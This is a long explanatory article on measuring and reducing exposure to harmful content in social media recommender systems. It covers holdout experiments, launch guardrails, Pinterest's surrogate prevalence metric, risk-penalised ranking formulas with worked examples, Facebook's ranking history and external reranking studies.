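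A long-term holdout can measure part of the ranker's past effect. Suppose prevalence is 0.10% in the ranked feed and would be 0.08% if the same users switched to chronological feeds today. In a holdout that has never had the ranked feed, it is 0.06%. Prevalence in the ranked feed is then 1.25 times that in the chronological feeds (0.10 / 0.08), but 1.67 times that in the holdout (0.10 / 0.06). The difference comes from the accounts that people followed because of the ranker. Even 1.67 is probably too low, since people in the holdout see posts that others pass on from the ranked feed and may get the same suggestions of whom to follow.

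For overtly harmful content, Lum and Lazovich instead suggest counting views without comparing them with any baseline, since any exposure is undesirable. This is sensible for monitoring what users are exposed to, and it removes the temptation to excuse harmful views because a chronological feed would have produced them too. But a company can't determine from the count alone whether to change the ranker or hire more reviewers, so it still needs at least one comparison.

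### When users decline what the recommender offers

Many audits of YouTube have used accounts that click on recommendations regardless of content, and several found that this leads to more extreme videos. But studies of real viewing records found that recommendations are not the main route to such videos. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) propose that the findings differ because the recommender suggests niche content but most people don't choose it.

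One simulation had 600 users, 600 items on five topics from far left to far right, and a recommender that suggests what similar users have consumed. Far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue. For users who started with one far-right item and then picked at random from the suggestions, the far-right share of the suggestions rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. In a second simulation, users were more likely to pick the items that suited them. Extreme topics never made up a larger share of their consumption than if the users had chosen freely from the whole catalogue. Compared with free choice, the recommender reduced the consumption of extreme content.

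The mechanism depends on how niche a topic is, not on its politics, so it would apply equally to videos about Japanese carpentry. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the model as something like an existence proof. It shows that the conflicting findings can both be true, but not that YouTube works this way. The researchers did not test how the results change under other settings.

The objection is strong for audits of YouTube, where a viewer sees a title and a thumbnail and can decline the video. An account that clicks at random there may watch much more extreme material than a typical person would. The objection is much weaker for a feed that people scroll through. A violent picture on Instagram has already been on the screen when someone decides to ignore it, and Meta would count a view. The ranker still learns from what people ignore, and this affects their feed later, so an audit should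 use accounts that respond to posts in a plausible way. The accounts in Morosini and colleagues' audit did so, and still saw more toxic posts in the ranked feed.

Random clicking doesn't give an upper limit on exposure either. Someone who clicks on every video about extreme dieting will probably get more of them than an account that clicks at random. The average user's lack of interest is little reassurance, because for many harms the people drawn to the content are the ones at greatest risk.

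The standard that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use also suits these people poorly. It counts a topic as amplified only if users consume more of it than their own preferences would produce. A teenager with an eating disorder may want videos that encourage starvation, and a recommender could then fill half of her feed with them without amplifying anything under this definition. An audit for harm should therefore include accounts that imitate vulnerable users, compare what the recommender shows them with a baseline that doesn't depend on their wishes, and report the results for these accounts separately from the average.

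## Measuring harm in every ranking experiment

Companies usually change a recommender one part at a time, such as a weight, a model or a filter, and A/B test each change before launching it to everyone. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Decisions about which changes to launch largely determine the recommender's design, so a harm metric influences that design only if the people making those decisions see it beside the engagement figures.

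### Which metrics decide a launch

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which a company can pursue an objective. The last column below applies them to harm.

| Level | Use | Harm metric |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | Goal for a team or the whole company | Prevalence |
| Holdback | Team goal over 6 to 12 months, measured against users without the new features | Difference in prevalence |
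| Launch | Decision after a test of one or two weeks | Difference in prevalence |
| Ranking formula | Choice of posts on each request | Risk score |

A company can set a topline goal for prevalence and still leave prevalence out of its launch tests. The ranking team then launches whatever raises clicks and time spent, and a separate safety team has to make up for any extra harmful views by removing posts faster.

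Tests that report only engagement also tend to favour harmful content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which hid toxic text from a random group of them for six weeks. On Facebook, that group spent 9% less time and saw 27% fewer ads. If Facebook had tested the same change and measured only engagement, it would probably have rejected the change.

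Once experiments report prevalence, the team must decide which results block a launch. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) describes two kinds of check. A deterioration check blocks a change if the metric gets significantly worse. A non-inferiority check blocks it unless the test rules out a worsening beyond a set margin. The decision rule in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) requires every guardrail metric to pass the non-inferiority check.

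The choice between a deterioration check and a non-inferiority check matters most when the metric is imprecise. Suppose the margin of error for the change in prevalence is ±20%, and a new ranker really raises prevalence by 10%. A deterioration check would block it only about one time in six. A non-inferiority check that tolerates a 5% rise would almost always block it, but would also block about 93% of changes that have no effect on prevalence. Few product teams would accept blocking so many of those changes, so an imprecise harm metric will probably end up in a guardrail that rarely blocks anything.

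A company can also have a person review doubtful cases. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents run and judge recommender tests. The system blocks a change after a severe deterioration and refers it for human review after a moderate one. Ofcom's *Volume 2 Service design and user choice* covers the testing of recommender systems, but a testing rule can't make an imprecise metric more informative.

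### The cost of labelling every arm

The direct way to measure prevalence in a test is to label a sample of views from each arm, or group of users who get the same version of the product. At a prevalence of 0.10%, a company would need to label more than six million randomly sampled views per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% change. Dividing the labels between high-risk and low-risk views in the best proportion, as in the earlier example, would reduce this to about a million.

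Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, consider a budget of 60,000 labels per arm per day at Pinterest. They estimate that this would add up to around a billion labels a year for a single category of content. Pinterest runs hundreds of experiments at once, and a bulk labelling job takes 10 to 24 hours. The company could realistically label each arm only once, and only in a small fraction of its experiments.

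### Pinterest's surrogate

Pinterest instead uses a surrogate metric, a cheap measure that it calibrates to stand in for direct labelling. The logs show which items each arm viewed, and a model has already scored those items. The company divides the scores into buckets and uses one labelled sample from the whole platform to estimate the share of views in each bucket that are harmful. It then calculates

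prevalence in an arm = Σ cₖpₖ

where cₖ is the share of the arm's views in bucket k, and pₖ is the share of views in that bucket that are harmful.

In the following example, each arm has a million views. The control arm keeps the current ranker and the treatment arm gets a new one.

| Risk score | Harmful share of the bucket | Control: views | Control: harmful | Treatment: views | Treatment: harmful |
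|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.03% | 989,000 | 297 | 991,500 | 297 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3% | 10,000 | 300 | 8,000 | 240 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 40% | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 200 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | 997 | 1,000,000 | 737 |

Estimated prevalence is 0.100% in the control arm and 0.074% in the treatment arm, a reduction of 26%. Nobody has labelled any views from the experiment itself.

Mistakes in the bucket rates affect both arms, so they distort the comparison less than they distort the individual figures. If the true rate in the top bucket were 50%, prevalence in the control arm would be 10% higher, but the reduction would change only from 26% to 28%.

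The method assumes that a bucket's rate is the same in every arm. Xu and colleagues found that rates were fairly stable across countries and parts of the product, but warn that they can differ between topics. For example, an Art item and a Home Decor item with the same score for being AI-generated may not be equally likely to be AI-generated. The surrogate could therefore misestimate the effect of a new ranker that moves views from one topic to another.

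The calibration sample also needs enough items with high scores. When Pinterest samples by views alone, about 80% of the sample falls into the lowest of ten equal-width score buckets, and each bucket above 0.3 gets about 2%. Sampling by views multiplied by the score gives every bucket at least 7%. When harmful items are rare, Pinterest starts with many narrow buckets and merges adjacent ones until each contains enough labels and enough harmful items.

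### Three experiments at Pinterest

Xu and colleagues compared the surrogate with direct labelling by a language model in three experiments. The first removed high-scoring items from a major recommendation surface, using a different score threshold for each of two content categories. The second changed the icon for hiding or reporting content, and they did not expect this change to affect prevalence. The third affected only a small part of the first category's views, so they expected a small change. Pinterest altered the published values for confidentiality, so the values are illustrative.

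| Experiment | Category | Direct labelling: control → treatment | Change | Surrogate: control → treatment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1 | 3.61% → 2.91% | −19.4% | 3.81% → 2.78% | −27.0% |
| Filtering | 2 | 1.32% → 1.01% | −23.5% | 1.36% → 0.87% | −36.0% |
| Interface | 1 | 3.44% → 3.31% | −3.8% | 3.39% → 3.40% | +0.3% |
| Interface | 2 | 1.32% → 1.40% | +6.1% | 1.39% → 1.35% | −2.9% |
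| Small change | 1 | 3.83% → 3.67% | −4.2% | Average of daily differences | −4.2% |

In the filtering test, both methods showed significant reductions, but the surrogate's were considerably larger. This can happen when a filter removes items using the same score that the surrogate relies on.

The paper states that all the surrogate estimates lie within the 95% intervals from direct labelling, but one does not. For the second category, the surrogate estimate of prevalence in the treatment arm is 0.87%, below the interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. The difference is small, and Pinterest's alterations to the numbers may have caused it.

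The two methods agree less well on the size of the reduction, which matters more for a launch decision. Judging by the intervals for the separate arms, direct labelling found a fall of 0.70 ± 0.28 percentage points in the first category and 0.31 ± 0.15 in the second. The surrogate's estimates of 1.03 and 0.49 points are both just above those ranges. The surrogate also has sampling error, so chance could explain the gaps. Still, it seems more reliable for showing that prevalence fell than for showing by how much.

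One round of direct labelling cannot detect small changes, because chance alone can produce differences of several percent. In the interface test, neither method found a significant effect, but direct labelling gave differences of −3.8% and +6.1% by chance. The 4.2% reduction it measured in the third experiment was not significant either (p = 0.31).

Pinterest could detect that reduction with the surrogate because it recalculates the surrogate every day, and the daily values were consistently lower in the treatment arm. Its sign test counts the days on which each arm had the higher prevalence. If the change had no effect and the days were independent, about one in 500 ten-day experiments would show the higher prevalence in the same arm every day. For the third experiment, the p-value was below 0.001.

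This probably overstates the evidence, because the days aren't independent. The same people stay in each arm, so if the treatment group happened to have slightly fewer fans of the category, its prevalence could be lower in that group every day even if the change did nothing. The sign test correctly found no effect in the interface test, with p-values of 0.75 and 0.25, but that is only one experiment. Pinterest could find the sign test's false alarm rate by running it on many pairs of groups that see the same product.

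Xu and colleagues don't identify the two categories they tested, and the examples they name are ordinary content attributes such as recipes, gardening and AI-generated content. The tested categories had a prevalence of about 1% to 4%, while most harms in platforms' public reports are at least several times rarer. Calibrating on so few harmful items would make the bucket rates less certain. Pinterest uses the system for trust and safety experiments, content quality experiments and its company-wide holdout, but the published tests don't show how well it works for rare harms.

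The system covers more than 20 times as many experiments as direct labelling did, and its dashboard returns a result in under ten seconds. The system needs no extra labels because it reuses those from Pinterest's daily prevalence measurement. A company without a similar measurement programme would have to pay for regular calibration samples.

In about 300 audits, the surrogate's 95% interval contained the directly labelled estimate 92% of the time. This is good agreement, since the labelled estimates have sampling error too. But some audits covered the whole platform and others covered single arms, and Xu and colleagues don't report them separately. Agreement is easier for the whole platform, because the bucket rates come from the same stream of labels. The audits also compare levels of prevalence, not differences between arms, and the filtering test shows that the surrogate can estimate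 levels well but still estimate differences poorly.

### Effects that take longer than the test

A survey of 13 organisations, cited by Sigerson and colleagues, found that most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. Participants at the workshop said a ranking change can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on how many people use a social platform each day. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady rate, only a little over a quarter of it appears within two weeks. Harm can also build up slowly. In the experiment on X, for example, the ranked feed changed which accounts people followed over seven weeks.

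A short test usually gets the direction of an effect right. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, found that conclusions from two weeks of data at Netflix matched those from 63 days about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so much of the agreement was about changes with no detectable effect. The two-week data identified only 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched after 63 days.

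Sigerson and colleagues report that reversals are rare overall but more common for changes to content quality signals. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranker with fewer quality terms, including one against clickbait. After a month, these users viewed about 0.4% more content, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

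In both cases, a two-week test would have shown the quality terms reducing engagement. Workshop participants cautioned that reversals are overrepresented in published examples because they make more interesting stories, so a company can't assume that reducing harm will eventually raise engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found lower engagement over six weeks, which is too short to show what would have happened after two years.

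People who leave the platform can also distort the result. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show that a change can increase retention during a test and reduce it permanently afterwards. This happens when a quick gain in one group of users hides a loss that builds up in a larger group. The same process could improve a harm metric for the wrong reason. If the people who see the most harmful content leave, their views are no longer counted and prevalence falls.

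### Effects on people in the other arm

Users in different arms of a test read each other's posts. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic content, the posts and comments people wrote became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. In a platform's own test, some of these milder posts would reach the control arm and lower the prevalence of harmful content there too.

Suppose a new ranker would reduce prevalence from 0.10% to 0.08% if everyone had it. In a test on half the users, prevalence might fall to 0.095% in the control arm and only to 0.085% in the treatment arm, because users in each arm see posts from users in the other. The company would measure a reduction of about 11%, although a full launch would reduce prevalence by 20%.

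Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, found evidence of such spillover on X in Nigeria. Their experiment covered 73,136 users who had engaged with ethnic hate, and targeted some of them with video messages from celebrities. They then looked at 400 accounts outside the experiment that these users often reposted. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience in the treatment group, its loss of people outside the experiment who had reposted its hateful posts rose by 4.5%. Jahani and colleagues suggest that X's ranker showed these accounts to fewer people once engagement with them fell. They found no spillover among the participants, who rarely reposted one another.

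*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) found a weaker link between seeing toxic content and sharing it. After researchers removed personalisation from a platform's feed, users who had seen the least toxic content saw more of it but didn't share more, while those who had seen the most shared less. The amount of spillover therefore seems to depend on the users, and a company can't correct for it with a standard factor.

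Most tests also miss how creators respond. If 1% of users get a ranker that demotes insults, someone who posts insults loses at most about 1% of their audience and has little reason to change. After a full launch, the loss could be much larger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that platforms' long-running experiments with chronological feeds also measured effects only on viewers.

Rankers in a test can also influence each other, because they often learn from the same data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a test that gave some countries a new ranker favouring recent content. Among the countries that kept the old ranker, those whose viewing overlapped more with the treated countries' viewing engaged more with recent content. This suggests that the old ranker had learned from people using the new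 one.

A company can avoid this by training each ranker only on data from its own arm, but each ranker then has less data and may perform worse. It can also assign each cluster of similar users, or each country, to a single arm, which reduces spillover between people as well. The estimate is then less precise, because there are far fewer clusters than users.

### Using holdouts to measure many launches together

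Small increases in prevalence can add up over many launches even when each is too small for a single test to detect. Pinterest designed its surrogate to detect changes of 2% to 5%, so it would probably miss each of a series of 0.5% increases.

A holdout can reveal the combined effect of successive changes to a recommender. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Netflix that included 8,559,252 subscribers and lasted 60 days in early 2025. One arm kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement as the company launched it. Netflix studied what people watched, but a company could also compare the prevalence of harmful content between the arms.

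Direct labelling is more practical with only two arms. With 60,000 random labels per arm per day for 60 days, a company could detect a change of about 7% in a prevalence of 0.10%. The company can also survey users in both arms. Cunningham and colleagues report that Instagram did this in 2020 and found that recent product changes had reduced how severe users said bullying was, but not how common it was.

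A holdout doesn't show which launch caused a change, so if prevalence has risen, the company has to go back to the individual tests or withdraw changes one at a time. Spillover still affects the comparison. The old ranker may also get worse if it stops learning from new data, which would make the current version look better than it is. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, warns that companies learn nothing from most long-term holdouts, and recommends them only when the company has a clear question.

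Companies can also withhold safety measures to find out how much harm those measures prevent, but this means knowingly exposing people to content that the company would otherwise have removed. Meta says in *Integrity holdouts*, updated in March 2026, that it delays enforcement on a small share of violating content for up to 28 days, but never for severe violations such as child exploitation. Another version of the page sets the maximum delay at 7 days.

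## Putting harm into the ranking objective

Launch tests and holdouts affect which ranker a company uses, but that ranker may still order posts by predicted engagement alone. A company can change this by including harm in the ranking calculation.

### From prevalence to a risk score

A ranker can't minimise prevalence directly, so it has to use a risk score. This works if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the views of posts scored 2% are views of harmful content. Adding up the scores over all views then gives the expected number of harmful views. Many classifiers produce scores that aren't probabilities, but a company can convert them to probabilities using labelled buckets like those in Pinterest's surrogate. The conversion may become inaccurate once the ranker selects posts by their scores.

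Reducing the number of harmful views is a better goal for the ranker than reducing prevalence. Showing an extra post with below-average risk lowers prevalence but still adds to the expected number of harmful views. A ranker built to lower prevalence could therefore do so by keeping people scrolling through mild content.

The right score may also depend on the user. Cunningham and colleagues mention a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce the "unhealthy" content viewed by the most exposed 5% of users, rather than by the average user. A company could do something similar by weighting the same risk more heavily for those users.

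### Four methods and a five-post feed

A hard filter removes every post whose risk is above a threshold, however engaging the post is. Demotion keeps such posts in the running but multiplies their ranking scores by a factor such as one half. A penalty term lowers every post's score in proportion to its risk:

score = engagement − λ × risk

Here λ (lambda) is the number of engagement points the company will give up to avoid one expected harmful view. *CoSimRec* (2026), a simulation of coordinated manipulation, uses a longer version with four penalties, each with its own weight. Finally, the company can cap total expected harm and have the ranker maximise engagement within that limit.

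Suppose a feed has room for three of the five posts below. Their risks are far higher than those of posts in a real feed, to keep the arithmetic simple. Demotion halves the score of any post with a risk above 25%, and the penalty uses λ = 15.

| Post | Engagement | Risk | Score after demotion | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 60% | 6 | 3 |
| B | 9 | 30% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 8 | 15% | 8 | 5.75 |
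| D | 7 | 5% | 7 | 6.25 |
| E | 5 | 10% | 5 | 3.5 |

The filter removes posts with a risk above 50%, and the cap allows an average of 0.60 expected harmful views per feed.

| Method | Posts shown, in order | Engagement | Expected harmful views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | A, B, C | 29 | 1.05 |
| Hard filter | B, C, D | 24 | 0.50 |
| Demotion | C, D, A | 27 | 0.80 |
| Penalty | D, C, B | 24 | 0.50 |
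| Cap | B, C, D in two thirds of feeds, A, C, D in the rest | 25 | 0.60 |

Demotion drops Post B but keeps Post A, which is twice as risky, because Post A is engaging enough to stay in even with its score halved. A factor of 0.4 would have pushed Post A below Post E. Demotion by a fixed factor is therefore least effective against the most engaging posts, and a small change in the factor can change which posts are kept.

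The filter and the penalty happen to choose the same three posts, but the penalty puts the safest one first. This should reduce harm further, since people don't always scroll to the end. The filter is a better choice for content such as child abuse material, where no amount of engagement should count in a post's favour. But the filter does nothing about a post just under its threshold, so Post B stays at the top of the feed with a risk of 30%.

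### The exchange rate between engagement and harm

Suppose 1,000 feeds have the same five candidates and a combined cap of 600 expected harmful views. If every feed shows B, C and D, the total is 500, which leaves room for 100 more. Replacing B with A in one feed adds 3 points of engagement and 0.30 expected harmful views. The ranker can therefore make the swap in about 333 feeds, which raises total engagement from 24,000 to about 25,000 points.

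If the company lowered the limit from 600 to 599, the ranker would have to reverse the swap in 3.33 feeds and would lose 10 points of engagement. This loss of engagement per unit reduction in harm is the limit's Lagrange multiplier.

The algebra connects the cap to the penalty. To maximise total engagement while keeping total harm within a limit, we maximise

total engagement − μ × (total harm − limit)

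where μ (mu) is the multiplier. The limit is a constant, so for any given μ the best feed contains the posts with the highest values of engagement − μ × risk. This is the penalty formula with λ = μ. The correct μ is the one at which total harm just meets the limit. In the example it is 10, because Posts A and B then both score 6, and the ranker can mix them in whatever proportion uses up the allowance.

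The exchange rate changes as the company lowers the limit.

| Expected harmful views per feed | Replacement | Engagement lost per harmful view avoided |
|---|---|---|
| From 1.05 to 0.80 | D for B | 8 |
| From 0.80 to 0.50 | B for A | 10 |
| From 0.50 to 0.30 | E for B | 20 |

The first reductions in harm sacrifice the least ranking value. A harm limit above 1.05 has no effect, and its multiplier is zero. If the limit is below 0.30, no three of these posts can meet it, so the feed would have to be shorter.

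A penalty fixes the trade-off between engagement and harm but lets the amount of harm vary, while a cap does the reverse. Suppose predicted engagement doubles for every post during an election. With λ still at 15, the ranker would show A, B and C again, and expected harm would return to 1.05 per feed. Under the cap, harm would stay at 0.60 and the multiplier would rise to 20. A company that uses a penalty therefore has to revise λ whenever it changes its engagement weights.

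A cap is practical on a large platform because the company can solve a small problem for each user instead of one enormous problem for all its feeds. *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations* (2016) describes a feed that maximises clicks while keeping advertising revenue above a minimum. The system first estimates the multipliers for the platform-wide limits, then uses them to optimise each user's feed separately. A limit on harm could work the same way.

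Any ranker that uses a risk score alongside engagement trades harmful views against clicks. Few companies would be comfortable writing down how many clicks a harmful view is worth, but outsiders may be able to infer the rate from what a company launches.

### When recommendations change what people want

The five-post feed treats people's tastes as fixed. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), a team that included researchers at Meta, show that a penalty can be useless under that assumption. In their model, the recommender never suggests harmful items, but users who reject its suggestions may find harmful items elsewhere. The company maximises

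p(click) − λ × p(harm)

If a fixed share q of the items people find for themselves is harmful, then p(harm) = (1 − p(click)) × q. Every additional click prevents some harm, so the recommendations that get the most clicks also cause the least harm. Adding the penalty therefore doesn't change which recommendations are best, whatever the value of λ.

This stops being true if people's tastes move towards what they consume. A recommendation can then get a click today and make harmful items more appealing later. For example, a harmless video about dieting can lead someone to look for extreme ones. Chee and colleagues' method calculates where each user's tastes would eventually settle and chooses recommendations for that point.

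They tested it on film ratings, with 100 films and 100 users in each of five genres, and counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated any aspect of it "severe". Compared with recommendations that treated tastes as fixed, their method lowered the probability of choosing a harmful film by roughly 15% to 31%, depending on the genre. It also raised clicks in every genre. In science fiction, the probability of harm fell from 5.4% to 3.7%, while the probability of a click rose from 75% to 81%.

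In this test, the users' tastes changed according to the model's own equations, so the percentages don't predict what a real platform would achieve. The model also assumes that the platform has already filtered out everything harmful. Real feeds contain harmful posts that nobody has detected, and a penalty can push those down even if tastes never change. The result is still a good reason not to judge a recommendation only by the risk of the post itself.

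Changing the ranking formula can also affect what the recommender learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a video platform added a constant to the scores of clips that remind people to sleep. The design let the platform study both how users behaved and how the recommender later adjusted.

### What Facebook tried

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe the change. Facebook gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being, but the documents show that the company was also worried about a decline in comments and other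 engagement.

MSI contained no term for harm and relied on the assumption that comments and reshares were better for people than passive viewing. Time spent fell, as Facebook had predicted, and the decline in comments slowed. But company researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents attracted particularly many of the comments and reactions that the new formula rewarded.

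The measured benefits to users were small. In a 2018 test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, MSI ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and users who had been kept off it for six months.

For civic and health content, Facebook in spring 2020 reduced the formula's boost for posts that people were likely to reshare or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that the reduction limited the spread of false content. When staff proposed extending it to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But according to a staff memo, the company would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

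Later experiments came closer to penalizing harm. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to predict which posts they would call bad. Demoting those posts strongly made objectionable content less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts more weakly. This left more objectionable content in feeds than the stronger demotion had, but it did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

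The report gives no effect sizes, so we can't calculate what exchange rate the stronger version would have required. A Facebook spokesman said the company never made a feed change solely because of its impact on time spent.

### Signals other than engagement

Facebook's question about the world is an item-level survey, which asks a sample of users about a particular post. Because few people answer, the company trains a model to predict everyone else's answers and gives the prediction a weight in the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used such surveys.

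Adding predicted survey answers or dislikes to ranking has moderately reduced harmful content. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that a model predicting dislikes, using signals such as people clicking the X to hide a post, reduced the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%. The share of posts that users called worth their time also rose by 3.3%.

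The predictions are weak for any single post. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, and several found that the same model performed differently for different users or types of content. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion.

Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but the workshop's organisers knew of no clear public evidence for this.

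### Experiments that rerank real feeds

Researchers outside the companies can now test ranking changes with browser extensions, which reorder a feed before the user sees it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on X, run in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 US participants. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The study took these attitudes from earlier social science research, an approach developed in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023).

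Flagged posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds at the start. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down one group's feeds for a week, which amounts to demoting posts above a threshold. The group's exposure to flagged posts fell by 91.2% compared with its control group. Afterwards these participants rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale (95% range 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment, people who saw more flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.48 degrees colder.

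Participants who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions. The range for warmth is wide, so the lasting effect on attitudes could be close to zero or twice the estimate.

The early version of the paper reported no significant change in engagement, but the version published in *Science* in 2025 found a drop. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

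A larger and longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. It ran for about six months around the 2024 US election. Two alternatives only reordered posts. Both favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also penalised insults, moral outrage and similar qualities. The other three added or replaced posts, for example by inserting news from credible sources.

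The five alternatives together reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this index, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. Two alternatives had significant effects by themselves: the one that subtracted points for toxic qualities (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). Favouring constructive posts without penalising toxic ones had no significant effect, although the difference between this version and the one that subtracted points for toxicity could be due to chance.

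These effects are small, and only three of the ten planned outcomes changed significantly. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who mostly used their phones received little of the treatment. It also couldn't change what other people posted. Both limits probably make the estimates smaller than the effect of a full launch, though nobody has tested this.

More surprisingly, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's ranker had already maximised time spent, the change could not have increased it, so X may have been able to reduce hostility without losing any use. The trade-off in the five-post feed applies only after a company has made all the changes that reduce harm without reducing use.

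Reducing exposure doesn't always change attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) cut the content people saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% during the 2020 US election. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that the experiment covered more than 15,000 users over three months and found no measurable effect on their beliefs or political attitudes, even among those who consumed the most content from these sources.

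A researcher quoted in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) warned that platforms might use the study to clear themselves of blame. The study shows that a company can greatly reduce exposure and still find no change in the outcome it cares about. But only some users had cleaner feeds, and only for three months, so the study can't show how years of exposure affected everyone.

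### The costs

Companies measure lost engagement more closely than any other drawback of penalizing harmful content. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people spent less time on Facebook when the extension hid toxic posts, and they moved some of their use to platforms where it hid nothing. One company's penalty may therefore reduce harmful views on its own platform by more than it reduces its users' total exposure.

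Measuring how a safety change affects engagement can put people at risk. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed document, first reported by Bloomberg, about a safety change that TikTok kept from 10% of its US users to measure this effect. That group was about 15 million people, far more than a company needs to detect a small change in average use. It included a teenager who died, though this doesn't show that the change would have prevented the death.

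The system also harms people when it demotes their lawful posts by mistake. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) notes that moderation models often misclassify harmless posts that share words or phrasing with hateful ones. Someone who quotes an insult to condemn it may reach fewer people and never find out, because demotion leaves the post up.

When a harm is rare, even an accurate classifier flags many harmless views. Suppose 0.1% of views are harmful in each of two languages, and the classifier catches 90% of them in both. Its false positive rate is 0.2% in the first language and 1% in the second.

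| Per million views | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful views flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless views flagged | 1,998 | 9,990 |
| Harmless views flagged per harmful one | 2.2 | 11.1 |

Speakers of the second language lose five times as much harmless content for the same protection. The company could use a higher threshold for that language, but the classifier would then miss more harmful posts there. Training a better classifier for the language would avoid this choice. Until then, the company should calibrate the risk score separately in each language, so that a score of 5% means the same thing in both.

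Demotion can also affect some political groups more than others. Facebook developed a model to demote "hate bait", meaning posts that follow its rules but provoke hateful comments. Roose and colleagues report that the company limited the model to Facebook groups after its policy team found that wider use would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, who oversaw this work at Facebook, denied that politics was the reason. He said that applying the model to pages could punish publishers for their followers' comments and let attackers get a page demoted by flooding it with abuse.

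A classifier can affect one group more than another without being biased, because that group may post more harmful content. To check for bias, a company can have experts label a random sample of each group's posts and compare the classifier's false positive rates.

Broader measures to reduce harm can also hide a lot of ordinary political speech. When researchers removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds in 2020, people saw less content from untrustworthy sources, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. But the share of political content also fell by nearly 20%. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, studied more than five million posts by 40 news organisations from a period in which Meta gave news and politics lower priority. They found that news became less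 visible, which illustrates how demoting a whole topic also hides the parts that aren't harmful.
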